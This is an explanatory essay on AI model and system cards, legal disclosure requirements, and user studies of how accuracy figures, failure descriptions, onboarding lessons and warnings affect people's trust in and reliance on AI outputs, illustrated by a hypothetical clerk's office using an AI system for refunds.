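For ordinary content, integrators can find a suitable threshold without the developer's figures. *How to select thresholds*, a guide from Unitary, which sells content moderation software, recommends that they label a random sample of their own content, choose a measure of success, and try every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Integrators cannot do this with child abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. They can still measure precision from their reviewers' decisions on flagged images, but those decisions don't cover the images that the classifier missed, so integrators depend on the developer for recall figures. OpenAI could measure recall because the US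 National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave it controlled access to data from past cases.

A developer that publishes a weak result risks having critics and buyers hold it against them. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products are better or worse. A buyer who rejected OpenAI's classifier because of the 61.3% might choose one with a larger, undisclosed gap. Several of these writers had campaigned for such cards, and Margaret Mitchell was the lead author of the original model card proposal, so their approval is not surprising. Tech Policy Press's *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes the earlier silence partly to the market. Hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, who reward good information, but few suppliers offer child-safety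 tools.

OpenAI's card can also inform its readers more easily than a card for a general-purpose model can, because the classifier performs a single task, the readers are organisations with staff to review images, and the error figures are directly relevant to a decision they have to make. Without such figures, integrators have to guess. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about its general moderation tool, one developer asks whether to allow a flagged image if its score is below 50%.

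ROOST's review tool, Coop, also puts cards in front of integrators by including a place for a model card with every outside classifier it connects to. If the maker has provided no information, the fields stay empty, and the person setting up the classifier can see what is missing. The people who use the platform never need to read the card. Similarly, the manager of the clerk's office could read that the system gets half of all refunds wrong and set up the software to send every refund to a person.

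### Cards that readers can try out

Another option is to redesign the card so that more people can use it themselves. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interactive Model Cards* for a small model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. They began by showing mock-ups to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in the field would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. One asked how many people would read so much text in advance, since some people open documentation only when they run into a problem. Even an expert misread the results at first, thinking that the model did well on a particular group before noticing how few examples the score was based on.

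The researchers then built a working card. Readers can type in a sentence, see how the model labels it and record whether they agree. They can also upload their own data or select a group of sentences, such as those that mention veterans, and see how accurate the model is on that group. A warning appears when a group is too small for a reliable result. The card also explains technical terms and hides the finer details until the reader asks for them.

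Crisan and colleagues tested an interactive model card with 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no formal training in the field. In an hour-long interview, each analyst explored an ordinary model card, watched a demonstration of the interactive one and then explored it. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four felt overloaded with information. In Hugging Face's survey, most of the eight respondents were overwhelmed by an interactive card from one of the same researchers.

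These opinions are favourable, but the researchers did not test whether the analysts could predict the model's mistakes or make better decisions with it. The analysts always saw the ordinary card first and received a demonstration only of the new one, which may have raised the new card's ratings. They preferred the new card with or without its interactive parts, because the information was easier to understand. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clearer writing and layout, which are much easier to provide than interactive features.

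Trying out examples can also mislead users. Three correct answers out of three may feel like proof, but by the Wilson interval they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%. An interactive card can counter this by showing the results of many similar cases beside the user's own. Chatbot users can already try their own examples, so those stored results would be the most useful part of the card for them. For example, the small business owner could select Igbo and see the score for that language, rather than only Anthropic's average over 42 languages.

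### What the law requires developers to disclose

Most users cannot choose how a developer presents its information, but legislators can require developers to provide some of it. The main rules differ in who must receive the information and how fully it must cover performance.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Information on performance | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | the public | results of catastrophic risk assessments, from large developers only | since January 2026 |
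| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | integrators | no specific results listed | since August 2025 for new models |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | organisations and professionals that use high-risk systems | expected accuracy and what may affect it | from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US rule on certified health software | designated users in healthcare | validity and fairness in tests | from January 2025, with removal proposed that December |

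SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

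A system card can serve as this report, and the opening pages of the Fable 5 card briefly cover several of the required items. Anthropic states that Claude is multilingual and outputs only text, that a usage policy applies, and that the support page is the point of contact. SB 53 requires a developer to state which languages a model supports, but not how well it handles each one. It also doesn't require the developer to notify individual users when a restriction affects their requests. A developer can therefore comply without answering the translator's question.

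Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well. Annex XII lists the minimum content, including the intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs, technical requirements for integration, and information about the training data. The annex does not require success rates or typical errors, even though an integrator can hardly understand a model's limitations without them.

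The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for meeting these duties. The form marks each item as intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Details of computing power and energy use, for instance, are for the authorities. Integrators receive the items marked for them and can request further information they need, which providers should normally supply within 14 days. The form has no field for results by task, so an office that wants to know how a model handles refunds would have to ask or run its own test. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the documented information.

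Article 13 comes closest to the six-item checklist. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness, and requires clear instructions for use. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy users can expect, how it was measured, and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret the output. The provider must describe the arrangements for human oversight, but does not have to compare the system with unaided work or estimate how long a check takes.

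These instructions are for "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recruiter would receive them but someone asking a chatbot about a rash would not. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

The American rule on health software, which the US health department issued in 2024, is more specific about what the reader should find. It applies to certified software such as electronic patient records. If a developer supplies a predictive tool with that software, designated users must be able to read plain-language descriptions of 31 "source attributes". These include the intended patients and users, unsuitable uses, known risks and limitations, how often the developer updates the tool, and measures of validity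 and fairness. A clinician with access could therefore check whether the makers of a sepsis prediction tool had tested it on patients from other hospitals, although the developer can mark some items as unavailable, including results from tests on outside data. In December 2025, the department proposed removing the source attributes from its certification requirements, so a hospital that depends on them should require the same information in its contract with the supplier.

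## Describing strengths and weaknesses before use

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require developers to state the accuracy of high-risk systems. Developers can also describe the kinds of cases on which a system fails, teach users rules with worked examples, or warn them about a particular limitation. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, mostly on single-task classifiers, such as those that decide whether a photograph contains a traffic light.

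### A single accuracy figure

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how people respond to an overall accuracy figure. In the first experiment, 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read about the two people on each of 40 real speed dates, including how one had rated the other. They predicted whether the one who gave the rating wanted to meet again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

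The researchers told some participants that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the figure. (The figures were true. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies and chosen dates on which all four agreed.)

The stated accuracy affected how often participants switched to the model's prediction and how much trust they reported. After 20 dates, participants learned how often they and the model had been right, which for the model was 80% in every group. The stated accuracy had a smaller effect from then on. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

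Two further experiments varied the accuracy that participants observed. The stated accuracy still affected trust after the model got every date right in the first half, but had at most a very small effect after it got only 55% right. Observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the stated figure. An exploratory analysis suggested that people trusted the model more after seeing it outperform them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Overstating a system's accuracy may therefore make people trust it less than its real performance would have led them to.

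Yin and colleagues told participants how often the model had been right so far, but many users never learn this. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may not find out whether the reply was correct, so an accuracy figure they read at the start could influence them for much longer than it influenced the participants.

Telling users a model's accuracy can raise their trust even when the accuracy is poor. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half the reviews were fake, so a model with 50% accuracy was no better than a coin toss. Participants still trusted the predictions more when told that the model was 50% accurate than when given no figure. Explaining the accuracy as a number of correct answers out of a total reduced trust, and a claim of 50%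 then had almost the same effect as no claim.

In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and identified similar-looking animals with a system's help. Four types of information about the system all increased their trust in its recommendations. Participants also trusted wrong recommendations on tasks that they usually got right themselves.

### Accuracy on similar cases

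An overall figure gives users no reason to accept one output and reject another. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a figure for cases like the user's current one. In the study, 272 people, about 50 per group, predicted whether each of 40 Californians earned more or less than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone, and the others saw predictions from a model that was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

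To find the model's weak spots, the researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, to predict whether the model would be right. The tree was only 66% accurate, but it also grouped people with similar details, and the researchers calculated how often the model had been right in each group. One set of participants saw the relevant group's accuracy beside every prediction, for example "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", but saw no reasons for the model's errors. Another set saw the model's confidence in each prediction.

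The table gives the average scores and compares how readily participants followed the model's predictions. The odds are the chance of following a prediction divided by the chance of not following it.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right predictions | Odds of following wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| the prediction only | 79.0% | baseline | baseline |
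| with overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | up 32% | up 33% |
| with model confidence | 82.5% | up 106% | down 7% |
| with accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | up 123% | down 18% |

People who knew only the overall accuracy became more willing to follow predictions, by about the same amount whether the predictions were right or wrong. The two figures that varied from case to case each roughly doubled the odds of following right predictions. None of the changes for wrong predictions was statistically significant. Compared with showing the prediction alone, the two varying figures raised scores by 3.5 and 2.5 points, or between 1 and 1.5 more right decisions out of 40.

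An experiment by Behzad and colleagues gives little reason to prefer either showing people a model's accuracy on similar cases or showing them its confidence. They conclude that accuracy on similar cases helped people calibrate their trust slightly better, but the difference between the two groups was not significant, and the confidence group had the higher average score.

The small change for wrong predictions combines two large, opposite effects. The researchers chose the model's eight mistakes so that four came with below-average accuracy on similar cases, which was a useful warning, and four with above-average accuracy, which was misleading. Participants who saw this figure had 45% lower odds of following the first four mistakes and 88% higher odds of following the other four.

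A measured capability profile might mislead people less often. In the clerk's office, only 10 of the system's 60 mistakes are in sorting, where its success rate is above average. The other 50 are in refunds, where the profile would make the clerk more cautious.

### Descriptions of where the system fails

A description in words can also identify a weak spot, and users can apply it across cases. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements of how a system performs on a particular kind of case. They argue that fixing a known failure is often impractical, because new training data can be expensive and repairing one fault may cause others. They recommend short descriptions that help users decide what to do and cover only common or serious failures, since people start to ignore constant warnings.

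The researchers ran three experiments with 225 people in total. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews in one, labelled satellite images in another, and identified birds in the third. Instead of using a real model, the researchers chose the AI's outputs so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only three of ten cases from two weak groups. In the bird experiment, the weak groups were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker that are easy to confuse.

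In each experiment, a third of the participants worked alone and a third saw the AI's outputs. The rest saw the outputs too, and whenever a case came from a group the AI handled poorly, they also saw a description of the weakness, such as a statement that the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time. All participants who saw the AI's outputs read that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases they saw.

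The descriptions helped some people correct the AI's mistakes. On the woodpeckers, participants who saw only the AI's outputs did worse than those working alone, because they accepted wrong labels for birds they could have identified themselves. Participants who also saw the descriptions did no worse than those working alone.

The descriptions also appeared to make people rely more on the AI for ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that users see a system as more dependable once they can attribute its errors to a particular kind of case. In Lee and See's terms, the users' trust became more specific. On ordinary reviews, the AI's outputs alone raised accuracy by about 14 points compared with working unaided, and outputs with descriptions raised it by about 20. That difference was not significant, so this effect is less certain than the correction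 of mistakes on woodpeckers.

The overall results are also modest. Participants who had the AI with descriptions scored higher than those working alone on reviews (95% interval 6 to 22 points) and on birds (0 to 16 points). They did not score significantly higher in any experiment than participants who had the AI without descriptions, though with about 25 people per group, only a large difference would have been significant. On satellite images, people got about 90% right unaided and noticed the AI's errors without help.

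The descriptions produced no significant improvement on either group of reviews where the AI was weak. Participants knew when the AI was probably wrong, but people working alone got only 56% of the reviews right, so their own judgment was little help. Choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been more accurate, because if the AI is right 20% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants evidently did not do this consistently. An instruction to do so might have worked better than the percentage alone.

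Practice also seems to matter. Participants who saw descriptions started the review task at about the same accuracy as those who saw only the AI's outputs, then improved by about 0.6 points with each review, or 18 points over the whole task. However, the descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again.

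### Rules taught with examples

Cabrera and colleagues chose their weak groups in advance, but a developer with a real system has to find them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding the cases where people rely on an AI wrongly, describing those cases in words, and teaching users what to do about them.

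The method starts by having participants do the task once without the AI and once with it. For each case, the researchers record whether the person was right, whether the AI was right, and whether the person relied on it. Software then converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers.

Next, the software searches for a region, a neighbourhood of similar cases, where people would make fewer mistakes if they followed a single rule. The rule is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the gain in a region is

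gain = (mistakes people make now) − (mistakes they would make under the rule)

If people make 30 mistakes on 100 photographs of motorways at night, and would make 18 by always using the AI's answer, the gain from that rule is 12. The software keeps a region only if the gain is large enough, the region is neither too small nor too large, and the rule suits most of the cases in it. The regions it finds depend on the users as well as the AI, because telling people to ignore the AI where it is weak does not reduce their mistakes if they already do so.

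A language model then drafts a description of each region from 15 cases inside it and five outside. The software looks for an outside case that fits the draft and an inside case that doesn't, and the language model revises the draft to account for both. In one example, the region was empty highways at night, but the first draft didn't mention that there were no cars. After the software found a busy city street as a counterexample, the revised descriptions specified a clear, uncongested highway.

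Finally, users take a short lesson on each region. They try one case and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description and the rule, see how well people and the AI do in that region, and can browse more examples. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong. In an earlier study by members of the same team, participants had to work out the patterns themselves, and only half did so correctly. Those who succeeded performed significantly better, so the researchers now put the rules into words.

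Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people per group looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photographs of roads. In the second, participants answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw advice during the task whenever a case fell into one of the regions.

| Condition | Traffic lights: right answers | Exam questions: right answers |
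|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| people alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| people with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| people with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| people with AI, after lessons, with advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| people with AI and advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points to 82.6%, a significant gain, and participants took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. They also used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of photographs compared with 16.5%. People who only practised on examples from a rival method, without reading any rules, scored 80.4%. That is not significantly better than no lessons, but it is also too close to 82.6% to show that the rules mattered more than the practice.

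On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants, so there was little to gain from overruling it. Its short explanations also sometimes included expressions of doubt, which already gave participants a reason to be careful. Advice without lessons lowered accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question, although the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant at the usual level.

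Even the participants without lessons had read a card about the AI, which the researchers modelled on Mitchell's model card. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to a card, not whether the card itself helped. For the traffic-light task, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% with one to four, and 86% with none. Participants could hardly use these figures, because they would have had to find the traffic lights first. By contrast, they could usually tell whether a photograph showed a highway at night.

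The search for regions is also less reliable than the result on traffic lights suggests. The researchers simulated an AI with known strengths and weaknesses on road photographs and checked whether the software could find them. The match was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rival methods did little better or worse. A developer who uses such a tool should confirm each rule on new cases before teaching it to anyone.

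### A warning about a limitation

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied a more general kind of disclosure. They showed a representative sample of 418 people from the UK an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Each prediction came with scores for melanoma (a skin cancer) and for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the image areas that had influenced it. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators earned a bonus.

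Before the task, participants saw one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three had two examples each, showing two confident predictions, two uncertain ones, or one of each. The fifth had one of each and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

Only the introduction with the warning reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance, and even that effect did not appear on every measure. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of performance. The group with the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust showed no reliable effect.

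The warning also did not make people more cautious. Participants who saw it rated their trust at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. They had received more information overall, so this may be another case of information raising trust regardless of its content. The best test of the warning itself is to compare them with the group that saw the same two examples without it, and trust did not differ significantly between those groups.

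The cases that participants saw appeared to matter far more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets of 15 images, and the set explained 31% to 33% of the variation in how well their case ratings matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that what users experience matters more than what they read beforehand.

This comparison probably overstates the role of experience. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap between ratings and performance would have varied from set to set even if everyone had given the same ratings. The set explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about 5%. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses, and the researchers found no sign that their calibration improved over the 15 images. The experiments by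 Yin and colleagues, in which people learned how often the model had been right, are better evidence that experience can outweigh a description.

The warning was also hard to act on because it did not identify the images the AI was likely to get wrong. The participants had only one fixed image of each lesion, whereas someone using such an app at home could photograph a mole several times and see whether the result changed.

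### From classifiers to general-purpose assistants

Of these experiments, only the one with exam questions used a general-purpose language model, GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Developers have to decide which findings are likely to apply to current assistants.

A description of a chatbot's weakness is useful only to someone who has a better option than accepting the output, and lay users often don't have one. People working alone got 53% of the exam questions right, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants did no better when they overruled the model. A description for lay users should therefore name an alternative, such as a source to check or a professional to ask.

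The gains in accuracy are harder to transfer to a general assistant. The researchers used ten regions to describe when to rely on the AI even for the single task of looking for traffic lights. People give an assistant thousands of kinds of task, and no developer can record how users behave on all of them. An integrator that uses a model for two or three jobs, as the clerk's office does, works in conditions much closer to those of the experiments.

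An assistant's output is also more complicated than a label, since a letter may have the right tone but state the wrong refund. Mozannar and colleagues considered only rules for using or ignoring the AI's answer, and left rules for working together with it to later research. Someone using an assistant can correct part of an output, so a description of the typical error should help them more than it helped people choosing between two labels. Cabrera and colleagues expect descriptions to differ for systems that write text, describing faults such as bad grammar instead of giving percentages.

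Timing also differs. In the experiments by Cabrera and colleagues and by Behzad and colleagues, the information appeared beside the case it applied to, because the software already had a group label for each case. To do this, a chatbot would first have to classify the request, for example as a refund calculation. Users who read the description only before they start have to remember it and recognise the task themselves.

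Nearly all the participants were also online volunteers paid small amounts for tasks in which they had no personal stake. Professionals might notice more of a system's failures on their own and need descriptions less, or they might be better able to correct the failures that a description points out. The clerks would be better able to correct them if they can work out a refund from the order record.

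### Writing a profile entry

Suppose the clerk's office has tested its system on 100 refunds and wants to tell staff the result. The table shows a typical vague statement next to an entry that covers all six checklist items.

| Vague version | Profile entry |
|---|---|
| The assistant is highly capable but may sometimes make mistakes with complex calculations. Please review important results. | **Refunds:** On 100 recent complaints, version 2 with the price list got 50 refunds right, and clerks working alone got 70. It most often leaves out the delivery charge, and the letter still looks correct. Before sending, check the total against the order record, which takes about three minutes. |

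The vague version would also be true of a system that got 99% of refunds right. Clerks would not know whether a refund counts as a complex calculation, how often mistakes happen, or what to look for when they review a letter.

The entry begins with a task that clerks recognise as soon as they open a complaint. It gives counts instead of percentages because, in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, an explanation in terms of frequencies stopped people from treating a 50% success rate as a recommendation. The counts also show how large the test was. By the Wilson method, the system's true success rate could be from 40% to 60% and the clerks' from 60% to 78%. The office can therefore be fairly confident that the clerks do better, but a figure such as "50.0%" would look more exact than it is.

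The last sentence gives clerks an instruction, which the descriptions in the hotel-review experiment did not. The office could instead have told them to work out every refund by hand, since they get 70 in every 100 right and the system gets 50. Checking the system's refunds is better if the check finds enough of the errors. Suppose it finds 45 of the 50 errors and never rejects a correct refund, and the clerks get 70% of those 45 right when they redo them. The office would then send out about 81 correct refunds in every 100. If the check found only 10 errors, the total would be 57, and the entry should tell clerks to work out refunds by hand.

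The profile also needs an entry for sorting, which the system does better than the clerks. Without it, some clerks may read about the refunds and stop using the system altogether. The profile should list the jobs on which the office has not tested the system, because other clerks may assume the system is reliable at everything the profile leaves out.

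## Choosing the length and the moment of disclosure

The clerk's office now has a profile entry for refunds and will need one for each other job it has tested. It could give new clerks the whole profile to read before they start, show the matching entry beside each letter, or put a general warning on every screen. A longer text can include more of the facts a clerk needs, but a clerk who skims it may miss the one that matters.

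### Whether more information helps

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of information in a simulated market for AI systems. In economics, a "lemon" is a bad product that buyers cannot tell from a good one. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right and earned a small bonus if it was. A new pool of systems then replaced the old one, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

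Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. The bad systems with high labels represent products that do well on a benchmark but badly in use. One group saw a second label, for the quality of the data behind each system. Together, the two labels completely separated the good systems from the bad ones.

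The number of bad systems in the pool also varied. The table shows how often someone would be right by choosing at random among the systems with the best labels. For comparison, the researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own.

| Bad systems among the ten | Names only | Accuracy label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| six | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| nine | 23% | 34% | 90% |

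In a market with six bad systems, the accuracy label makes delegating worthwhile by raising its success rate from below the person's own to above it. With nine bad systems, people who see only the accuracy label do better deciding for themselves. The researchers tested both labels only in the market with nine bad systems.

The accuracy label led to 1.2 more correct decisions in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was not significant. The label hardly changed how often people delegated, but it helped them delegate to better systems. Showing both labels led to three more correct decisions in every ten than showing names alone.

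The group with both labels could still have gained a lot by delegating more. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions, although they could identify a system in every pool that was right 90% of the time. They earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating, a loss equivalent to about five right answers out of 30. This implies that they got only about half of the decisions they kept right, barely better than tossing a coin. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI. The labels also left out the fifth item on the checklist, a comparison with unaided work. Participants could have made that comparison from the feedback, but only by keeping their own tally.

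Experience was a poor substitute for labels in this market. People who saw only names overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates barely improved over the 30 decisions. Users of one stable system may learn more from experience, as participants did in the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that light disclosure rules may work better than complex, detailed reporting. They point out that people who saw only the accuracy label in the market with three bad systems did as well as people who saw both labels in the market with nine. But the first group had seven good systems to choose from, and the second had one. In the market where the researchers tried both versions, the fuller one worked far better, though only 30 people saw it. "Full disclosure" also meant just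 two labels per system, and a system card contains much more. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding a fact that separates good systems from bad ones, but it gives little indication of how long a document should be.

### A short card against a long report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a short card with a longer impact assessment report that gave the same content in more detail. The card described an AI system's purpose, its risk level under the EU AI Act, its benefits, its risks and how the company reduces them, and where to report a problem.

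The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts, and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each read the card for one imaginary system and the report for another. One system identified supermarket customers by their faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words that recommended or opposed the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

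| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card scored much better with every group. Seventy per cent of the public and 58% of each professional group preferred it, although some participants found it not detailed enough for a complex decision.

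The scores measure the quality of a written recommendation, and nobody in the study had to rely on an AI system's output. The scorers rewarded emails that were specific to the system and drew on risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card presents these subjects in separate sections, so a writer who followed them in order would cover most of what the scorers rewarded. An email could score well whether it supported or opposed the system, so the study does not show that card readers made better judgments about it. The card was also shorter and laid out differently, and either difference could have produced the higher scores.

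Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, but a short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Whether that is a drawback depends on how trustworthy the AI was.

The study supports a short first page for the manager who decides whether the clerk's office should adopt a system. It is less relevant to the clerk, who has already been given the system and must decide about one refund.

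### The case against mandatory disclosure

Legislators often respond to a lack of information by requiring more disclosure. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider attacked this habit in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, which is about products such as loans and medical treatment rather than AI. They argue that mandatory disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them usefully, and consumers read, understand and apply them. In their view it usually fails, most often because consumers don't do their part.

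Ben-Shahar and Schneider think consumers are sensible to ignore most disclosures, because someone who read every contract, privacy notice and safety leaflet would have little time for anything else. Each new disclosure may be reasonable by itself, but it competes with all the others for the same attention. They don't think plain language solves the problem either, because a complicated choice stays complicated when the form is short. They add that a disclosure law can do harm if it lets legislators avoid measures that would work better. In their view, people facing an unfamiliar decision mostly want advice, and raw data is a poor substitute.

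The argument applies well to system cards. An average card takes about two hours to read, and a person may use several AI systems, each of which changes several times a year. A law that required longer cards would not help the business owner with a contract to translate.

Disclosure can work even if most people never read it. Erlei and colleagues review the economic evidence and report that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. Mandatory nutrition labels shifted demand by making bad ingredients visible, but when labelling was voluntary, makers of worse products often disclosed nothing. A company that knows buyers will see its grade has a reason to improve its product, and the improvement also benefits customers who never look at the grade.

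The same review reports that public report cards on healthcare providers also led to risk selection, in which a provider can improve its results by choosing easier patients. An AI developer could similarly choose easier tests. Hygiene grades have another advantage over AI grades, which is that nearly every diner wants the same thing from a kitchen. A single grade for a chatbot would have the same fault as the clerk's 70%, so a useful grading scheme would need a separate grade for each kind of task.

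The reply therefore supports short, comparable ratings that an outsider can verify. It also gives some support for long documents if experts turn them into advice or pressure, as they did over the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. It gives no reason to expect ordinary users to read the long documents themselves.

### Telling people before they start

Many chatbots show the same short warning throughout a conversation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a warning with a longer explanation given in advance. Of the 500 participants, all US adults, 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first worked through a series of risk cards. Each card had the name of a risk, a brief explanation, a health conversation in which the problem occurred, and a description of what was wrong with the reply.

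The cards varied in two ways. Half the designs described general risks of language models and half described risks specific to health. Some participants also read about the causes of these risks, for example that a model generates text from probabilities and often cannot trace its sources. Everyone then watched the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with replies from GPT-5.2.

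Participants who had read risk cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for the others. This was a moderate reduction (d = -0.45). Researchers calculate d by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, so that they can compare effects across scales. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = -0.26). Explaining the causes made no significant difference.

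The cards did not make participants more confident in deciding when to use a language model. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, not a significant difference. The participants' comments suggest a reason, since many wrote that people should verify important information but few explained what they would verify or how. The cards described dangers but gave no instruction like the one in the last sentence of the clerk's refund entry.

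The effects also depended on the reader. In the group without cards, people who did worst on a two-question test of knowledge about AI trusted AI the most and were the most confident in their decisions about using it. The cards brought both ratings closer to those of people who knew more. Only the better-informed participants became more confident after reading the cards, while people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident.

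Reactions also differed by task. The cards made participants less inclined to prefer a language model over a web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They had no clear effect on preferences for emotional companionship, the only task for which every group preferred the language model.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues say the cards correct excessive trust, which is plausible for the least informed participants. But the experiment did not measure how often the model's health answers were right or whether anyone acted on them, so the lower ratings could be closer to the right level of trust or further from it. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of timing, because the cards came earlier than the disclaimer and contained far more information.

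*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested giving users information before and during use in one experiment. In spring 2024, 199 students on a university database course in Canada could use a tutor based on GPT-4 for an assignment. Just before they received the link, some read the tutor's full instructions, some read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. All had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds. For half the students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check the information.

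The tutor did poorly on the first question. Students answered it alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help, and lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1. But their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Neither text about the tutor prevented the loss of marks, though students who read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who read the unrelated text.

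Reading about the tutor's goals also raised expectations. Students who did so rated the tutor as more helpful before using it, and their ratings fell further than other students' after they used it. Describing what a system is for can therefore lead users to expect that it does the job well. The students asked for information about performance, which neither text contained.

The reminders within the replies look more useful. Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that these reminders may have reduced over-reliance on the tutor's wrong advice. About 42% of students who saw them left their first answer unchanged, compared with 36% of those who did not. The difference is small, and on a question the tutor handled badly, changing answers less would have been better whatever the students' reasons.

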